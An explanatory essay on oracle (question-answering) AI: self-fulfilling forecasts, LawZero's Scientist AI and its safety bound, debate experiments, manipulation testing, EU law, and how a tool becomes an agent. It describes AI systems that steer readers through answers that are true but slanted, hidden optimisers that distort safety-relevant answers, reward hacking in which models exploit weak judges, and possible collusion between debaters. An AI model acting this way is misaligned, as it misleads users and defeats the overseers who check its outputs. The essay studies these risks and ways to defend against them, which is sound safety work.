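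A range can leave a lot undecided when there are several fixed points. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed. With no forecast the chance is 40%, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. One rule gives the smallest consistent set, which contains only values between 10% and 40% and so leaves out the 80% and 90% forecasts. A second rule includes every self-fulfilling forecast and gives 10–90%, which tells her very little. Neither rule lets the oracle choose among the forecasts, but its designers have to decide which rule to use.

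To calculate the range, the oracle must also estimate how people would react to reports it never publishes. Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this, since only the published report produces an outcome to learn from.

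## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in outcomes?

The counterfactual design starts with an oracle that already pursues a high score, and arranges its rewards so that it gains nothing by steering its readers. LawZero hopes to train a predictor that never develops goals at all. Its design, the Scientist AI, goes back to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a paper that Bengio and twelve co-authors published in February 2025. According to the summary on LawZero's *Research* page, the dangers of AI agents come from current training methods. Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to build an alternative, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

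Fornasiere and colleagues compare the intended system to the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple down the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree, and a scientist who knows these laws can predict what will happen without preferring one result to another. Bengio and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (June 2026, revised July 2026) gives the most detailed argument so far that training could produce such a system.

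### Recording claims as claims

A language model trained on ordinary text learns from false statements as well as true ones. If people flooded the internet with pages saying that the Earth is flat, a model trained on those pages would tend to repeat the claim. A step called contextualisation would first turn each text in the Scientist AI's data into a record of who said what. For example, "The tablet halves the risk of a heart attack" becomes "The manufacturer's 2024 brochure stated: the tablet halves the risk of a heart attack", which is true even if the brochure is wrong.

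The same step works for sentences that are neither true nor false. "Hello!" makes no claim about the world, but it is a fact that a particular person said it. The step also applies to moral claims, so the designers don't have to decide whether such claims can be true.

Under this design, only direct measurements, the results of executed programs and proven statements enter the data as facts. Everything else is recorded only as a claim that someone made, with its source and date. Most of the data would be claims of this kind, whereas *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes the model as built on demonstrably true and false statements.

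Users would put their questions in factual form, asking whether the tablet works rather than what people say about it. The system therefore has to learn what the factual form means in fields where its data consists almost entirely of claims. To achieve this, Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider "X is true" as one possible explanation for every record of someone claiming X. They expect such facts to become the main explanations because a single fact can account for many records. If the tablet works, for example, that helps explain trial results, doctors' letters and patients' reviews in several languages.

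They present this as an assumption that developers would have to test, for example by checking whether paraphrasing or translating a question changes the answer. The assumption is most plausible where claims can be compared with measurements. Where people share a mistaken belief about something nobody has measured, "everyone learned this at school" may explain the records just as well as "this is true".

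### What the predictor calculates

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given some starting assumptions and all the data. The calculation starts with a prior, the probability before any evidence. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by how much more likely that evidence would be if the statement were true than if false.

Suppose the tablet has a 50% prior probability of working, or odds of 1 to 1. The manufacturer would praise it 95% of the time if it worked and 90% if it didn't, so the brochure multiplies the odds by 95/90 and raises the probability only to 51%. An independent trial would report a benefit 80% of the time if the tablet worked and 5% if it didn't, so a report of a benefit multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the probability to 94%. A thousand websites that copied the brochure would add almost nothing, because they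 would have copied it whether or not the tablet worked.

The Scientist AI would do this for whole models of cause and effect, with a prior that favours models with shorter descriptions. Nobody can do that calculation exactly, so developers would train a neural network to approximate it. The network receives a question and some context, returns a probability, and keeps no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues call the network honest, even when it is wrong, if its answer depends only on the prior, the kinds of model it considers and the data, and not on the answer's effects.

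A second component, the Explainer, proposes explanations made up of intermediate statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages over several explanations. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer need not be neutral, because the predictor checks its proposals. They would also start the predictor's network from random parameters, which encode no coherent goals, rather than from an existing language model.

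### Training that ignores what answers do

A training process is consequence-invariant if it never selects a system for the effects of its deployed answers. The score, the updates and the choice among saved versions of the network must depend only on a fixed dataset. So developers couldn't use thumbs-up ratings, or keep whichever version made the best predictions after release. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o would have broken this rule.

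The predictor may still learn what effects answers have. Training penalises it for misjudging how savers would react to a forecast, but not for causing a bank run.

Outcomes that developers observe after release may enter a larger dataset for a later training run. Bengio and colleagues point out that the current run doesn't reward a predictor for influencing that later data. But people also choose between designs, and customers choose between products. If they favour those whose published forecasts came true, they select for influence even though every training run obeys the rule, so the rule would have to cover those choices too.

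Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, as a kind of symmetry. Their example is a counter that moves one step left or right along a line. People publish the predictor's forecast of the next step, and the forecast affects how the counter moves. If the forecast gives a chance between 25% and 75% of a move to the right, that becomes the actual chance. The predictor can therefore influence the counter's direction without ever giving an inaccurate forecast.

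A predictor steering the counter toward +5 would announce a 75% chance of a move to the right whenever the counter was to the left of +5, and 25% whenever it was to the right. Nothing in the past or the laws of this world distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions. If it announces 75% at −3, it must announce 25% at +3. The predictor steering toward +5 announces 75% at both, so it is not consequence-invariant.

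Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior passes this kind of test. A predictor that answers 50% to everything also passes, so passing does not make a predictor accurate. A half-trained network would usually fail because its errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the training process to be symmetric, rather than the network at every stage.

The symmetry does not rule out a predictor that always pushes the counter towards zero, because that goal is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection also depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be expressed in the questions the predictor answers, and the paper does not analyse this. For example, a bank's failure and its survival have different causes and probabilities, so no simple swap of the two leaves everything else unchanged. In such cases, the argument depends more on the ban on using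 consequences in training than on the symmetry.

### Publishing an answer

Suppose a saver reads that a bank has a 98% chance of failing. She may conclude that the forecaster has seen something bad in the bank's accounts, and that other savers are about to panic. But when the forecaster works out what effect publishing 98% would have, only the panic is relevant, because publishing a number can't change last year's accounts. Statisticians call this the difference between observing an event and intervening to cause it.

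The Scientist AI would treat each of its published answers as an intervention. The predictor would learn to estimate, for example, how likely a petrol shortage would be if the system announced a 30% chance of one. A separate program, the scaffold, would then look for a fixed point, such as 60% in the earlier petrol example, and publish it. The results of this search would not go back into the predictor's training, an arrangement partly inspired by the counterfactual oracle.

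Before it releases an answer, the scaffold also applies a guardrail. The designers name a harmful event, and the predictor estimates its probability if the scaffold releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail compares the two estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold that answer. It would release an answer that raised the chance from 1% to 1.2%, because the log-odds would rise by only about 0.18.

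Answers that are each acceptable alone can be dangerous together. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.05 and the effects simply added, the total rise of 5 would take the harm's probability from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues accept that it is not enough for each answer to pass its own check, and that developers must check or assume that the whole series is safe.

The comparison also treats silence as the safe choice. If savers learn that the system stays silent whenever its forecast might start a bank run, its silence may start one. The guardrail would not attribute this harm to the system, because it counts only the harm an answer adds compared with giving no answer.

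### Choosing between forecasts that would both come true

In the earlier bank example, two forecasts, 20% and 98%, would each come true if published, so something has to choose which one savers read. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing the forecast that commits least to a particular future, but this rule ignores consequences and can therefore start a panic. A few months later, Bengio and colleagues allowed the scaffold to choose the forecast with the lower predicted harm, here 20%, provided that it uses an explicit and audited rule.

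Making the safer choice is steering, because the scaffold selects a forecast based on how it will affect savers. Bengio and colleagues describe the guarded system as intentionally sensitive to consequences and claim neutrality only for the predictor inside it. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the designers and their system together would probably count as an agent, because the system would publish different answers if its answers had different effects.

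An accurate forecast of 20% doesn't manipulate anyone, and a rule written in code is easier to read and dispute than a preference stored in a network's parameters. But reading the rule may not reveal its effects. Suppose a candidate's supporters vote in larger numbers when she seems to be winning, so that a forecast of either 35% or 70% would be accurate once published. The designers have named rioting as the harm, and the predictor expects more riots if she loses. The scaffold then publishes 70% and helps elect her, although its rule doesn't mention elections. An auditor would need to see the rejected 35% forecast to notice this.

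The audited rule and the guardrail both rely on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that underestimated harm in the right places could let a dangerous plan through both. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that training is very unlikely to produce such a predictor.

### The safety bound

For this argument, a predictor is dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the log-odds of the named harm by more than a limit set by the designers. The comparison is with a system that never answers. The main result is

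P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Predictors in the same band score about equally well in training.

- R_shell describes the starting point. Among networks with random parameters, some fraction of each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions.
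- C_bad describes what training does. It is a limit on how many times larger the dangerous fraction of any band can become during training.

If at most one in a billion networks in any band is dangerous at the start, and training multiplies this fraction by at most 1,000, then the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

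After training, the dangerous fraction of every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the dangerous fraction of all bands combined is too. The bound holds at every step of training, so it also covers predictors that developers stop training early.

Using bands makes the claim more plausible. Training makes accurate networks far more common than they are among random ones, as intended. C_bad excludes this increase and measures only whether training favours dangerous networks over equally accurate harmless ones.

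LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, but adds that the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. In the paper, Bengio and colleagues give no value for either factor and acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

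### Are dangerous predictors rare to begin with?

Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that a single mistaken answer is unlikely to cause. In their example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. They suppose that the predictor would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each user to cause this harm, or make 10,000 mistakes in all. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 predictors would make all of them.

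They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. The figure depends heavily on that assumption, and a network's mistakes often have a common cause. Suppose one network in 1,000 underestimates the harm of flattery in general. That one error might lead it to approve all 10,000 replies, so the dangerous fraction would be 1 in 1,000. If training could multiply that fraction by 1,000, the bound would again be 1.

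An appendix makes the argument geometrically. A predictor's errors on 10,000 questions can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. The arrow's length is the total size of the errors, and its direction shows how they are spread over the questions. Suppose 100 of the questions matter for the harm, and a predictor is dangerous only if at least 10% of the arrow's squared length lies in those 100 dimensions. If the arrow points in a random direction, the average share in those dimensions is 1%. By the paper's formula, the chance that the share reaches 10% is below 1 in 10^313.

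Real networks don't spread their errors this evenly, and Bengio and colleagues say the estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that many networks share. The flattery blind spot would be such an error. Their partial reply is that questions about safety must make up at least a set share of the training. A blind spot that affected many of those questions would worsen the predictor's score, so further training should correct it. A sharper form of the bound accounts for this by giving little weight to bands that training has mostly moved past.

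### Does training keep them rare?

The second factor raises an older disagreement. Training on accuracy might favour networks that pursue goals if goal-directed thinking improves prediction. Yudkowsky expected powerful question-answering to need something like goals, while Karnofsky saw no such need. In terms of the bound, they disagreed about whether C_bad is large.

Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in consequence-invariant training steers it towards the dangerous networks. The training program can respond only to what it measures, such as the size of an error or the direction of the parameter change that would reduce it. Training could favour dangerous networks only if these measurements happened to distinguish them from the others. In the example of the arrows, if nothing else raised the dangerous fraction, the measurements would have to multiply it by more than 10^313 to cancel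 its rarity.

The reply also applies to an inner optimiser that arises by accident, since it would need many coordinated errors to cause the named harm. Deliberate steering is therefore unlikely to arise by chance, but a network might first acquire a general tendency to pursue goals because that tendency improves its predictions. Its ability to coordinate errors would then have a common cause too.

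Researchers could test parts of the argument by training many networks, grouping those with similar scores and checking whether anything the training program measures predicts which ones underestimate harm. They could also search for dangerous predictors within a narrow band of scores. This search could refute the claim that such predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it could not establish the claim.

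The starting fraction is particularly hard to measure among highly accurate networks, which are the ones that matter. Nobody will find an accurate predictor of the world by drawing random parameters, so researchers can't sample such networks and count the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics for estimating such rare cases.

A weaker result does not depend on training preserving rarity. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the exact posterior, and the guarded system would then be about as safe as an ideal one built on that posterior. This assumes that training succeeds and that the ideal system is safe. The result offers no protection while the predictor is still short of the exact posterior, as every real predictor will be.

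### Knowledge that never reaches words

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model's answers to reflect what it has computed internally. Suppose a network has detected a pattern in a drug trial's data that indicates fraud. When asked whether the drug works, its answer might still match that of a human reviewer who trusted the trial. People who can't find the fraud themselves could not tell that the answer ignored it.

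The Scientist AI's design offers a partial remedy. The system distinguishes "a reviewer would say that the drug works" from "the drug works", so users can ask directly whether the drug works. The Explainer must state the considerations behind an answer, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities, such as a high probability of fraud alongside full confidence in the trial.

Bengio and colleagues concede that this works only for knowledge that the network can express in language. A network might also contain an optimiser that gives coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such an optimiser would have to be detectable in its explanations or make coordinated errors, and that the bound covers the second case. Their argument about hidden knowledge therefore depends on the same two factors that nobody can calculate.

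A related worry is that the posterior might favor the hypothesis that a hidden, malicious agent produced the data. The reply is that an honest predictor would then predict that the agent will do harm, and its higher estimates of harm would cause the guardrail to withhold more answers.

### What the argument leaves out

Even if both factors are tiny, the bound covers only dangerous patterns of error that arise inside the predictor. The theorem defines danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by what would really happen. If nothing in the data suggests that two medicines are deadly in combination, an honest predictor has no basis for withholding advice to take both. Patients might die, but the predictor would not count as dangerous under this definition.

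Four other kinds of risk fall outside the bound:

- The predictor may make uncoordinated mistakes because it lacks data or computing power.
- People may use an honest predictor to do harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should answer only factual questions and none about how agents behave, so that users can't ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Taken literally, this would also exclude forecasts of how savers will react to bad news.
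- Developers may build agents on top of the predictor, and those agents would need a safety argument of their own.
- Several predictors may influence one another. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether their result still holds when predictors interact.

The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior so that the posterior itself would steer people. A government that controlled the records could turn an honest predictor into a source of propaganda, although marking each claim with its source would make this harder.

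The designers must also define the harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem (the problem of making AI do what people intend) alone. They can use a less robust definition because it guides only the guardrail and the analysis, and training doesn't reward the predictor for getting around it. But the guardrail still wouldn't check for a harm that the designers forgot to name.

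### From argument to working system

The paper doesn't contain a finished algorithm. It lists what contextualisation must achieve but not how to do it, and it leaves efficient approximation of the posterior to future work. Bengio and colleagues describe a training method that might keep consequences out of the predictor's explanations of past data, but they haven't shown that it satisfies their mathematical definition of consequence-invariance. Contextualisation may be the harder practical problem, because a program would have to rewrite a very large amount of text and decide what counts as a direct observation. If an existing language model did the rewriting, its biases might enter the data.

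No working Scientist AI, and no published test of one, has been reported since the paper appeared. LawZero still describes the system on its home page as in development. The one experiment described on LawZero's research page used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while the models processed a particular sentence, and the models could easily identify that sentence. The experiment bears on whether a model might detect that it is being trained, but it does not test consequence-invariance.

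LawZero now has more resources for such tests. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments have also committed 300 million Canadian dollars, though LawZero describes the commitment as "up to" that amount.

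Patriquin reports that LawZero first wants to build a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, and that it has not decided what its eventual product will be. This immediate plan is more modest than building a new kind of oracle. Bengio told CBS News in *We're racing towards huge dangers* that LawZero had moved towards shorter-term goals because AI was advancing faster than he had expected. One is to demonstrate a way to train systems without almost systematically teaching them to cheat and hide it. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

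A guardrail that reliably recognised harmful actions would be good evidence that the predictor is accurate, but much weaker evidence that dangerous predictors are rare. If one training run in 100 produced a dangerous predictor, a laboratory that trained ten predictors would have about a 90% chance of producing no dangerous ones.

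## What can users, developers and lawmakers do about steering answers?

LawZero's guarantee depends on two quantities that nobody can calculate, and most users of an answering system have no say in its training. But users can check what the system tells them, developers can test how it presents facts, and lawmakers can forbid some of the effects of steering. People can also decide how much to let the system act for them.

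### Answers that anyone can check

Gwern, drawing on Bostrom, points out that some of an oracle's answers are easy to check, and that people can check a random sample of the others with more effort. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but if an oracle answers 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them and confirm the answer in a minute, even if the oracle is hostile.

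A mathematical proof in a formal language has the same advantage. A short program can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones, whoever wrote the proof and for whatever reason. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because the program would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Policy advice is much harder to check. If the road program predicts four deaths a year with a roundabout and six with speed cameras, and the council builds the roundabout, nobody will ever know how many deaths there would have been with the cameras. The forecast for the roundabout is also hard to test, because five deaths in one year would fit either number.

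Checking a sample of answers helps only if the slanted ones are fairly common. Suppose an oracle gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them slanted, and experts examine a random 5%. The experts have about a 64% chance of examining at least one of the 20. If the oracle slants only the one answer that matters most, they will miss it 95% of the time. An expert who examines a slanted answer still has to recognise the slant.

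### True statements and false impressions

Fact-checking would not catch the cholesterol program's one-sided answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats such answers as a limit of these methods, because readers infer more than the stated premises support. Splitting an answer into small statements can also lose what the whole answer implied.

Formal methods do better with arithmetic. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with companies' filed data and uses a program to test whether the numbers are consistent. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

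Developers can also tell a system to use only accurate facts. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. When GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief in it rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a further experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%, and belief rose by only 4.6 points. The instruction made much less difference when the model argued against a theory. Belief then fell by 12.9 points without the instruction and 11.0 with it.

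The instruction probably helped so much because about nine in ten of the theories were false, so the model had little true evidence to offer for them. On most policy questions, both sides can cite plenty of facts, so a rule against false statements protects much less against a slanted case.

### A second system that argues the other side

Costello and colleagues also tested whether a second conversation could undo the first. In one experiment, after a version of GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted the theory, another instance of the model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But the researchers had already told participants that the first conversation had misled them, a warning that an ordinary user would not get.

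In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and rebut each other, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. The opposing system could tell the cholesterol patient about the muscle pain and the size of her original risk. A fact-checker would have no reason to mention either, because neither corrects a false statement.

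Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers made sure that about half of the judges began with a false belief. In the basic version, two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants could question a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that every type of judge did better with debate than with a single adviser.

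An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups did better when judges voted and more confident judges' votes counted for more, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate did not raise accuracy further.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. This is a problem for developers, who would need AI judges to check millions of answers.

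Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and also acted as a critic, which was free to agree with the answer, while the weaker model acted as judge. The critic helped the judge in three of the pairs, mainly by making it less likely to accept wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, so a developer could get most of it without a long debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the problems all had answers that a program could check.

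These experiments used finished models, but developers can also train models on the results of debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with rewards based on a weaker AI judge's verdicts. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the rewards rose while accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near its peak for much longer.

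The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but this sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real mistake.

Training for debate rewards each system for its effect on the judge, so it deliberately produces steering as defined here. Its advocates hope that an opponent will make honesty the best way to win. This requires an opponent that knows what the other system left out and a judge who can follow the objection. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may overlook the same things, and neither will mention them. They might also cooperate against the judge, although Drexler argues that deceptive collusion between AI systems would need peculiar conditions and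 would be easy to disrupt.

### Testing for manipulation before release

Some developers have set thresholds for how manipulative a model may become before they require extra safeguards. Google DeepMind added one to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks covered by its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and said it would handle the problem through usage policies and rules for its models' behaviour. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models.

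Google DeepMind's threshold concerns what a model can do, and its definition doesn't quantify a "substantial" change. An honest model that explains things very well might come close to the threshold. The sponsored route planner would fall far below it, even though it steers every driver. Tests therefore also need to measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques, as Google's newer tests do.

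*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) presents a way to measure slant when every fact is true. Each of its 160 scenarios contains three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. A model summarises them once as a neutral assistant and once for an institution that wants a particular result, such as a bank that wants more customers. The instructions don't tell the model to mislead anyone. Both summaries start from the same facts, so a consistent difference between them shows how the institution's goal affects the presentation.

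The 12 models tested seldom left facts out. They mostly changed the order and the wording. Depending on the model, a favourable fact became 4 to 17 percentage points more likely to appear before an unfavourable one. Models also described the same facts in more flattering terms, for example by calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". The rarity of omissions is encouraging, but a summary has room for six facts, and an oracle answering an open question has to choose from many more.

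This test detects a slant that comes from an instruction. A slant learned during training, such as favouring the developer's products, would appear in both summaries, so the comparison could miss it. To catch that, developers would also need a reference summary from another source, such as a panel of people with opposing interests. The study didn't measure how the changes in order and wording affected readers' decisions.

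### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It forbids companies to sell, supply or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. It does so "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. The distortion works by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
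4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition covers effects as well as objectives, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone set out to distort behaviour. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, nobody needs to have intended the harm either. The dispute over whether a tool has wants is therefore largely irrelevant to this part of the law.

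Intent may still matter somewhat, because the first condition contains the word "purposefully". If this means a human purpose, a company could argue that its model merely picked up a manipulative habit from users' ratings. Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 are broader and include techniques that objectively aim to undermine people's free choice. On that view, a habit learned in training could count, because the test is what the technique does.

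The other conditions exclude much of the steering described so far. The chatbot that promoted sponsored books changed what people chose, but an unsuitable book is not significant harm. The forecaster that announces a 98% chance of bank failure does enormous harm, but its forecast is accurate and the savers who act on it make an informed decision. A chatbot that had learned to encourage vulnerable users to take drugs would meet the conditions much more clearly. The law targets harmful manipulation, so an oracle could shape events through true and relevant answers without breaking it.

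Enforcement would also be difficult, because a regulator has to show that people would have decided differently, and few users would complain, since they often don't notice that an answer has influenced them. The best evidence may come from the developers' own A/B tests. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which gives developers a reason to look for such effects before a regulator does.

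### A loop that turns a tool into an agent

All of these safeguards assume that somebody reads an answer before acting on it. Tallinn pointed out in May 2011, in emails he and Karnofsky published, that people could easily remove that step. He imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks an oracle which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The oracle still only answers questions, but the master program has a goal and carries out the answers, so the two together make an agent.

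Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would "probably though not definitely" be trivial. He questioned only how much the resulting program could accomplish, since one that just sends data might achieve less than a healthy person with plenty of money. He had also argued that people would not want to add the loop. His example was Google Maps, which can't drive a car unless somebody connects it to one, and he thought no reasonable person would find that easy or tempting.

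A person who always follows the tool's answers does the same job as the master program. If a driver takes every turn that her route planner suggests, her car follows the same route as a self-driving car with the same planner. Gwern writes that such drivers become "appendages" of the tool. The driver could still refuse to turn into a river, which protects her against obvious errors but not against an ordinary-looking route that takes her past a sponsor's restaurant.

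Users can come to obey a tool without deciding to. Gwern argues that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers, and that they gradually lose the skill to check them. His example is chess tournaments in which people play with computer help. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch their mistakes. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because the person had overruled the program or clicked on the wrong move. Once a tool reaches that level, a user who wants the best result on each question should usually do what it says. But if she always does, nobody will notice if its answers start to serve another purpose.

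### Will people keep the acting to themselves?

Gwern expects strong pressure to remove people from the loop, because users want results and advice is only a means to them. Human review also limits speed. If a task takes ten hours and a person's review accounts for five of them, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. As the machine gets faster, review takes up a larger share of the total time.

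His second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem, while a pure tool works with whatever people give it. An agent can also decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool on any task, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help. This argument covers only performance and leaves out the harm from an agent that pursues the wrong goal, which is the reason for wanting a tool.

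In June 2011, Karnofsky called the tool form "the right default expectation" for AGI and predicted that people would connect such systems to actions only when they were very confident it was safe. Around 2023, a commenter on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credited him with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate. By October 2026, the leading companies were selling both models that answer questions in a chat window and models that run code and operate other software by themselves, and developers had not waited for the confidence Karnofsky expected.

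Drexler accepts that competition will give machines control of fast, tactical tasks such as financial trading and missile defence. He argues that strategic decisions are different because people have time to consider them and more to lose from a mistake. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders could use its abilities without giving up their authority. Even when a plan requires an instant response, people can decide on it in advance, as governments do when they work out nuclear strategy over years.

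More broadly, Drexler proposes developing many specialised services, including services that build other services, instead of one general agent. A service that gives advice should score each option by what would happen if the client took it, as in the safe reading of Karnofsky's road program, so that pushing her towards an option doesn't raise its score. He warns that competition could still favour the advisers people find most appealing, just as it already favours false news stories that grab attention.

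Drexler and Gwern disagree less than they seem to, since much of Gwern's evidence concerns decisions that Drexler would also leave to machines. The weak point in Drexler's argument is his suggestion that a leader short of time could scan an excellent list of options and choose quickly by instinct. That keeps her in control only if the system that wrote the list was not steering her, because she will never consider an option it left out.

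Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, drew the opposite conclusion from the competitive pressure that Gwern describes. He argued that however safe an AI people build, somebody will be able to build a more powerful and less safe one, so everyone will eventually have to agree to stop. He thought oracles were a good place to stop, since they could still help people develop new technology and could even advise on how to build better oracles or a safe agent. He also expected that turning an oracle into an unrestricted agent would take more work than removing the restraints from an existing agent, though he was unsure how much more.

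Byrnes's most practical argument was that an outside auditor might be able to check whether developers follow the rule that "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen". He thought a rule that permits agents with low enough impact would lead to endless disputes about what is low enough. He assumed that researchers had already learned to build oracles that give honest, non-manipulative answers. He had low confidence in the post when he wrote it, and in 2022 he added a note that it had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

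One commenter replied that the line would be less clear in practice, because a government or company that had gained a lot from automation would insist that its next upgrade was still narrow AI and so exempt from Byrnes's rule. The rule also would not stop Tallinn's loop, since a second program can read the pixels and carry out the instructions. Lawmakers could close that gap by also regulating what people connect to the screen, but they could hardly forbid people from reading an answer and doing exactly what it recommends.
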